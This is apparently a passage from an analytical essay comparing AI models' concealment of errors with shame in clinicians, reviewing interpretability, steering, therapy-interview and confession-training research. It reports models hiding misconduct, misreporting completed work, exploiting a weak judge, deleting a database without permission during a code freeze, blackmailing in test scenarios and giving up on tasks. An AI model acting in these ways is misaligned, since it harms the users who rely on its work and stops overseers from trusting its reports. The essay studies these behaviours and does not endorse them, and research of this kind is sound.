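In Anthropic's experiments on destructive actions, making a model calmer made its behaviour worse. The opposite would be expected if distress drove misconduct in models, as it is commonly believed to drive concealment in clinicians. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission. They cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering.

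Steering with the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more common. Steering towards "frustration" or "paranoia" made them less common, as did steering towards character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active and negative ones less active in the steps before a destructive action than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think.

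Anthropic suggests that positive states push the model to act, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks, much as unhappy people ruminate. Yet in the earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards calm reduced cheating and blackmail. Calm therefore does not consistently make models behave better or worse, and it may affect hurried mistakes quite differently from planned deception.

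None of these steering experiments measured concealment. An agent can delete the wrong files and admit it immediately, and an agent that deliberates more might use the extra thought to confess or to prepare a better cover story. The model in the leaked-answer case had clearly thought about how to avoid suspicion, so frustration or paranoia would not necessarily have made it more honest.

Desperation matches the common belief more closely, rising with repeated failure and falling when the model cheats. In the failed proof that Peiris discusses, the "desperate" vector rose again when the model briefly doubted that its trivial trick would work. The fall after cheating looks like relief at finding a way out, but it could also mean only that the model's text was no longer about being stuck.

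Another long failure ended differently, with the model admitting that it could not answer. The question was simple, but the tool the model needed returned no output in 847 consecutive attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, and the "desperate" vector built up gradually. The "sorry" vector rose towards the end, as the model repeatedly drafted an apology for being unable to answer. It could have guessed, as many of the agents tested by Guo and colleagues did. One transcript cannot show why it admitted failure instead, but it does show that desperation does not always lead to concealment.

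### Earlier versions and later models

Both cover-ups, and much of Anthropic's internal analysis, involved earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Attempts to conceal rule-breaking occurred in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions during internal testing. Automated monitoring of coding sessions found clear cover-ups in fewer than one transcript in a million, and none from the final version, which had received further training. But a monitor can count only the cover-ups it detects, and Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other settings.

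These rates are far lower than those in the two benchmarks, but they measure something different. Anthropic counted active attempts to hide misconduct across ordinary work, where the model presumably had nothing to hide most of the time. The benchmarks also counted omissions, and they used tasks designed to create obstacles or temptations. More relevantly, Anthropic found that an early version of the model tended to misrepresent its work, for instance by inventing completed steps or knowingly submitting incorrect proofs for difficult math problems.

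Anthropic has released several models since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new signs that the model acts against its developers' intentions. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These overall judgments do not show whether the same features accompany cover-ups in newer models. However, Claude Opus 5's results in DecepEval show that misreporting continued after the early versions of Mythos Preview.

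### From a deceptive output to a deceptive mechanism

A model can produce a false report even if no mechanism inside it serves to mislead the reader. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tosses two coins. The first determines whether the program's output includes a plan to trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it includes a plan to admit this. A quarter of the time, the output describes a trader who cheats and hides it, although the tosses are independent. Shkolnikov identifies four mistakes that researchers can make when inferring the cause of an output, and tests them on the models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

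Asking a model afterwards why it hid a failure gives only weak evidence of the reason, because its explanation may not reflect its earlier state. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and could not yet have made different choices. Yet when asked later which option it had chosen, each model gave answers spread across all ten. When the instructions had already supplied a secret choice, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9 percent. In its analysis, Anthropic avoided relying on later explanations by recording the model's activity during the events.

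A model can also give a false answer by chance, even when it assigns the true one a higher probability, because most systems pick each word partly at random from the likely options. Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about a log of equipment faults. In most cases, the settings for picking words ruled out the less likely answer. When the settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish such accidents from preferences. Chance is a poor explanation of the leaked-answer case, though, because the model reasoned about suspicion and then acted on that reasoning.

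A model may also prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone, such as a factual mistake. To test this, Shkolnikov had the models play an automated trader that had used an inside tip, and varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, even though concealment brought no financial gain. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

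This is the most direct evidence here that what the reader knows can affect whether a model conceals something. One would expect the same of a clinician protecting their image, since hiding an error from someone who already knows about it achieves nothing. But a model would also behave this way if it had only learned from human writing that people keep secrets from those who don't already know them.

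A model that deceives may not have invented the strategy itself. Shkolnikov gave models a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful, and in another condition also told them to hide the source of a tip. The preference for concealment was 48 points higher in Gemma and 24 points higher in Qwen with this instruction than with the goal and circumstances alone. Even without such an instruction, a model may have learned the strategy in training, and Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a model has a deceptive objective of its own.

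That conclusion matters more for whether a model has aims of its own than for whether it has an analogue of shame. Clinicians also learn from senior colleagues when to keep quiet about an error, and their shame can be real even if their silence is learned. The question about shame depends on whether a state triggered by the model's own failure causes the concealment, wherever the habit came from.

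The leaked-answer case would be a good test of this. Researchers could restart the session many times from just after the leak and, in half of the runs, tell the model that the reader has already seen the search results. If the model then stopped widening the range of error, it had probably been doing so to mislead the reader. Researchers could then suppress the features for avoiding suspicion in some runs and the guilt-and-shame feature in others, and count how often the model reported the leak. If only the suspicion features mattered, the cover-up would look like a calculated attempt to avoid getting caught. If suppressing the guilt-and-shame feature made the model more open, that would be the first direct evidence for something like the common belief that shame leads clinicians to hide errors.

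The results of amplifying the features would be harder to interpret. Strongly amplifying the unsafe-code pattern made the model refuse, but in some of Anthropic's other experiments, moderately amplifying a feature linked to misconduct made the misconduct more common. An experiment that used only one strength could therefore suggest that guilt promotes concealment, prevents it or has no effect, depending on the strength.

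## How models present and defend themselves after mistakes

Shame in a clinician is partly about self-image, so a model would need a self-image to have anything like it. Developers train a persona that is supposed to be competent and honest, which a model can describe when asked but may have no tendency to protect. To protect its self-description, the model would have to behave differently when that description was threatened, for example by judging its own wrong answer more leniently than the same answer from another model. Words of shame or apology would not show this tendency, and describing itself the same way across many conversations would show only that the description is stable.

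### The agent that "panicked"

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent made by Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had apparently tried to cover up what it did. When Lemkin pressed it, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission.

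The agent wrote "panicked" afterwards, for a user who was demanding an explanation, so the word may not show that fear made it act rashly. People who have just wiped a database often say something similar, and a model trained on human writing could produce the word whatever had happened inside it. Shkolnikov's experiment with secret choices showed that a model's later account may not reflect its earlier state.

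The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack points out that Replit's own guide described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried this anyway and got his data back. The false statement made the damage look worse than it was, so it was probably an error rather than an attempt to protect the agent's image. An agent that can be wrong about its own software's undo function is also an unreliable source on its state at the moment of the deletion. Evidence of something like panic would have to come from recordings of the agent's internal activity before it acted.

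A lack of emotional words in a model's text is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A newer agent could therefore delete a database for reasons that never appear in its text.

### Models as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) studied how models describe themselves over longer conversations by treating ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked open questions about the models' past, work and self-criticism, then gave them standard clinical questionnaires, including an inventory of trauma-related shame. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client and wrote that it had no feelings to report.

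The other models expressed a good deal of shame. ChatGPT described being torn between shame and defensiveness when it had misled someone, and gave "If I'm not perfectly reliable, I'm unsafe or useless" as a core belief. Gemini attributed its fear of error partly to a public mistake about the James Webb telescope and wrote that it "would rather be useless than be wrong". These statements resemble the contingencies of self-esteem that Bynum and colleagues found in students, whose sense of worth depended on meeting some condition.

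The questionnaire scores were much less stable than these stories suggest. The table shows shame inventory scores (range 0 to 72) for the versions of Grok and Gemini. ChatGPT scored close to zero.

| Version | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Expert | 47 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 1 | 49 |

Showing all the questions at once changed Grok 4 Expert's answers from strong shame to almost none, and Gemini 3.0 Fast's from almost none to strong shame. One reason is that ChatGPT and Grok often identified a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, whereas Gemini often kept reporting symptoms. People's answers may also change when they see what a test is for, but rarely from one end of the scale to the other.

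The prompts in such studies may shape the answers, and Khadangi and colleagues' own experiments largely confirm this for emotional language. In 100 sessions, they varied the therapist's manner while giving a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. When the therapist was warm, 80 percent of sessions produced scores that would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person, and 96 percent did with a cognitive-therapy style. No session did when the therapist was neutral or set firm boundaries.

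Khadangi and colleagues argue that each model has a lasting way of describing itself, and that the setting determines whether the description sounds like a confession or a technical report. When they asked each question in a fresh conversation, so that the model could not build on its earlier answers, it mentioned nearly as many of the tracked themes (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). First answers averaged 2.33 themes whether or not the conversation continued. The themes also appeared when the researchers replaced therapy with a performance review, and telling a model that its emotional account was wrong did not clearly reduce them.

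This conclusion is plausible, but the count of themes makes it look stronger than it is. The eleven themes include training, constraints and pressure from evaluation as well as shame and worth that depends on being useful. Developers do train, constrain and evaluate these models, so the themes are stable partly because any accurate account of a model's past will mention some of these facts. Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have failed because its mention of punishment and training prompted the model to return to them.

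A model's self-description may also be stable but predict its behaviour poorly. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model gave largely consistent reports about which tasks it preferred, but that among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted what it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over simple, concrete ones. Similarly, a model that describes itself as terrified of being wrong might guess as readily as any other.

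### Standing by an earlier position

Luu and colleagues used cognitive dissonance to describe surgeons' conflicting thoughts about themselves, and the concept also offers a way to test behaviour. In a classic experiment, people write an essay supporting a view they do not hold, and afterwards move towards that view. The shift is larger if they believe they chose to write the essay, and may disappear if someone ordered them to. The usual explanation is that people who acted freely have to reconcile the essay with how they see themselves.

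Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*, later published in PNAS. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution. It then rated Putin's leadership on four questions, after being told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. The second and larger of the two experiments had 900 runs. In some conditions, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other.

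GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the view in the essay it had written. After a favourable essay, they were 0.95 standard deviations above the neutral condition when the model had been ordered to write it, and 1.24 above when it had a choice. After a critical essay, they were 0.81 and 1.09 below. Having a choice added a little under 0.3 standard deviations in each direction, so about three quarters of the shift occurred even when the model had no choice.

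That large shift under orders is unlike the human pattern. Lehr and colleagues accept that it may have a simpler cause, since a model predicts each word from the text before it, and a page of praise makes further praise more likely. They argue that this cannot explain why choice mattered. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality and found that better essays did not explain the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has "kernels" of something like a human self.

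The effect of choice does not require a self-image to defend, though. Readers will reasonably infer more about a writer's opinions if the writer freely chose to praise Putin than if the writer was following orders. A model trained to continue text in character could make the same inference about the assistant and answer accordingly, without any discomfort. Besides the offer of choice, the two sets of instructions also differed in that only one explained which essay the researchers needed and why.

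Researchers could test these explanations by showing the model the same exchange, including the essay, but attributing it to another assistant, and then asking the model for its own opinion of Putin. If its ratings shifted just as much, authorship would not matter. If they shifted only after its own essay, something closer to self-consistency would explain the change, although that could also be a learned habit of staying in character.

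The model also made no mistake in the experiment, because it did what the researchers asked. A test closer to a surgeon's situation would give a model a wrong answer, present it as the model's own in half the runs and as a colleague's in the rest, and then supply evidence against it. If the model protects its image, it should need more evidence to give up its own answer than a colleague's. Using current models would also help, since GPT-4o is several generations old.

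A psychiatrist working with Anthropic tested defensiveness more directly, using 400 emotionally charged prompts. Each was meant to provoke one of eight psychological defences, such as denial, rationalisation or blaming someone else. The test also included 75 control prompts, and another Claude model scored the replies. The share of defensive replies was 15 percent for Claude Opus 4, 11 percent for Opus 4.1, 4 percent for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's defensive replies usually analysed a subject at length where a person might have expressed an uncomfortable feeling.

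These figures suggest that newer Claude models sound less defensive. But each test was a single prompt and reply, so the model had not failed at any task before it replied. The scorer was also a Claude model, which may overlook defensive habits that it shares with the model it is scoring. A model can also sound calm while giving a false report. Claude Opus 5, a later model, often gave false reports in DecepEval's long tasks.

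### Failure and criticism

Anthropic also used automated monitors to study what makes its models sound upset in ordinary use. The monitors classified "apparent affect", meaning expressions that would indicate an emotion in a person. Of the conversations with earlier Claude models on its public website, 1.7 percent showed negative affect, and 97 percent of those involved both a failed task and criticism from the user. Claude Mythos Preview showed negative affect in 1 to 2 percent of cases, almost always when it was failing at something and most often when the user was also criticising it. In such sessions it expressed frustration and sometimes lapsed into self-criticism and rumination.

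When a simulated user kept criticising Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 for a mistake, the model first gave a standard apology, then its replies became more distressed with each turn. Later models generally did not escalate this way.

This pattern is closer to shame than desperation is, because the model's own failure triggers it and some of the response is about the model itself. However, failure and criticism usually occurred together, and they may have different effects. Models in training also expressed frustration after repeated failures when the only criticism was negative feedback from the task environment, so frustration does not require an angry user. Self-criticism might, since people apologise more abjectly to someone who is angry, and a model could have learned to do the same. Researchers could test this by having users angrily criticise correct work. If the model berated itself just as much,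 it would be responding to the user's anger rather than to any failure.

A model that criticises itself in front of the user is also being open about its mistake. Several people at Anthropic reported another behaviour that looks more like withdrawal. They said the model had given up on a task, written that it was too difficult and refused to continue even after they pressed it. The monitors did not flag these sessions for negative affect. DW similarly avoided a procedure after his patient's injury, but the model was open about giving up, and nothing suggests that an earlier failure caused it to do so.

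The psychiatrist interviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for about 20 hours, using methods from psychodynamic therapy, which looks for hidden conflicts behind what a person says. The psychiatrist judged its personality relatively healthy but identified three core concerns: being alone and lacking continuity, being unsure of its identity, and feeling compelled "to perform and earn its worth". On this basis, Anthropic's report predicts that the model will function well but carry distress rooted in fear of failure, and will probably suppress this distress to perform.

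If that is right, the model's sense of worth depends on its performance, and the same dependence makes errors so threatening to clinicians. But a method that looks for hidden conflicts tends to find them, and the psychiatrist described the model as attuned to the therapist's every word. Khadangi and colleagues' results show how much a therapist's manner can change what a model reports. They also found that models from three other companies tied their worth to being useful. All of these companies train their models to be useful, so the theme may accurately describe the job in a therapist's vocabulary. The prediction is also about hiding distress, and a person can hide distress while being honest about an error.

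### Owning mistakes without self-punishment

Developers can try to change how a model relates to its mistakes. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". It also hopes that Claude can find flaws in its own conduct without concluding that its commitment to ethics was never real. In the terms used for clinicians, Anthropic is trying to keep what is useful in guilt and leave out shame.

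Anthropic argues for this approach on the grounds that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse, because fear distorts their judgment. Steering towards calm made one Claude model behave better and another behave worse, so the evidence from models is mixed. A secure model may admit errors more quickly but also take less care to avoid them. Anthropic asks for both high standards and self-acceptance, but training may not produce both.

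It is also hard to tell whether the training has worked, because a company that trains a model to describe itself as secure should expect it to do so. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Mythos Preview expressed a more positive self-image than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude models' ratings of how they felt about their own situation rose sharply with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which the constitution was a large part of training, although Anthropic does not claim that one caused the other. In 83 percent of interviews, Mythos Preview wrote that its reports might be unreliable because they came from training.

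The psychiatrist's finding about earning worth conflicts with the constitution, which describes a Claude that needs no outside validation to feel confident in its identity. The interviews used an early version of the model, so later training may have changed this.

### Rewarding the admission separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change what a model gains by admitting a failure, without trying to change how it regards itself. After the model has answered a user, the developers ask it for a second output, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the original answer.

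In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote a number after each sentence as if it had checked. The letter's first sentence is marked 12 but has 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of failures it did not confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be a tenth if the model broke instructions in 44 percent of cases, and two fifths if it did so in 11 percent. OpenAI writes that the model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved, which suggests that the share is closer to a tenth. Almost all the missed confessions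 came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed.

A further experiment tested whether the model would also learn to cheat in its confessions. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the main answers and the confessions. In its main answers, the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so the answers scored better while getting worse. Its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure, apparently because telling the truth was the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

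Willison (2026) quotes a later post in which OpenAI researchers compare a confession to an anonymous tip line through which a model can turn itself in. Unlike a real offender, the model keeps whatever it earned by misbehaving, so the method reveals bad behaviour without preventing it, as OpenAI acknowledges.

In hospital terms, a confession is reporting rather than disclosure, because the developer learns about the failure while the user may still have the letter with the false word counts. To inform users as well, a developer would have to pass the confession on or train the model to admit the failure in its main answer.

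The results fit the explanation that the model hid its failures because of how it was rewarded, since it admitted them once it was rewarded for doing so. They do not rule out a state like shame, because separating the rewards could also have weakened such a state. Researchers could measure the model's internal activity before and after confession training to see whether anything changed besides how it reports failures.

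### How far character training carries over

A model that has learned to confess when asked, or to describe its mistakes calmly, may not behave any differently when it fails a task while working alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well Anthropic's training carries over to new situations, mostly using fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

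Training the model on thousands of scenarios very similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the training examples, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations, quite unlike the test, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader set of audits.

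In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. They also added about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good "mental health", for example by managing self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. This reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They are unsure whether the psychological content mattered, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

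Seven months later, Lindsey was less hopeful when writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to give Claude a particular character often affect only a limited range of situations.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found cases where training did not carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. They also noticed that models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the models had learned facts about a character without fully adopting it.

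Lindsey's caution seems safer to follow for hidden failures. The scenarios in Kutasov and colleagues' main tests involve harming other people, and a model could refuse to blackmail an executive but still leave a broken file reader out of its report. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the stories about self-criticism and another on equally admirable stories without self-criticism, then give both copies tasks they cannot complete and count how often each reports the failure.
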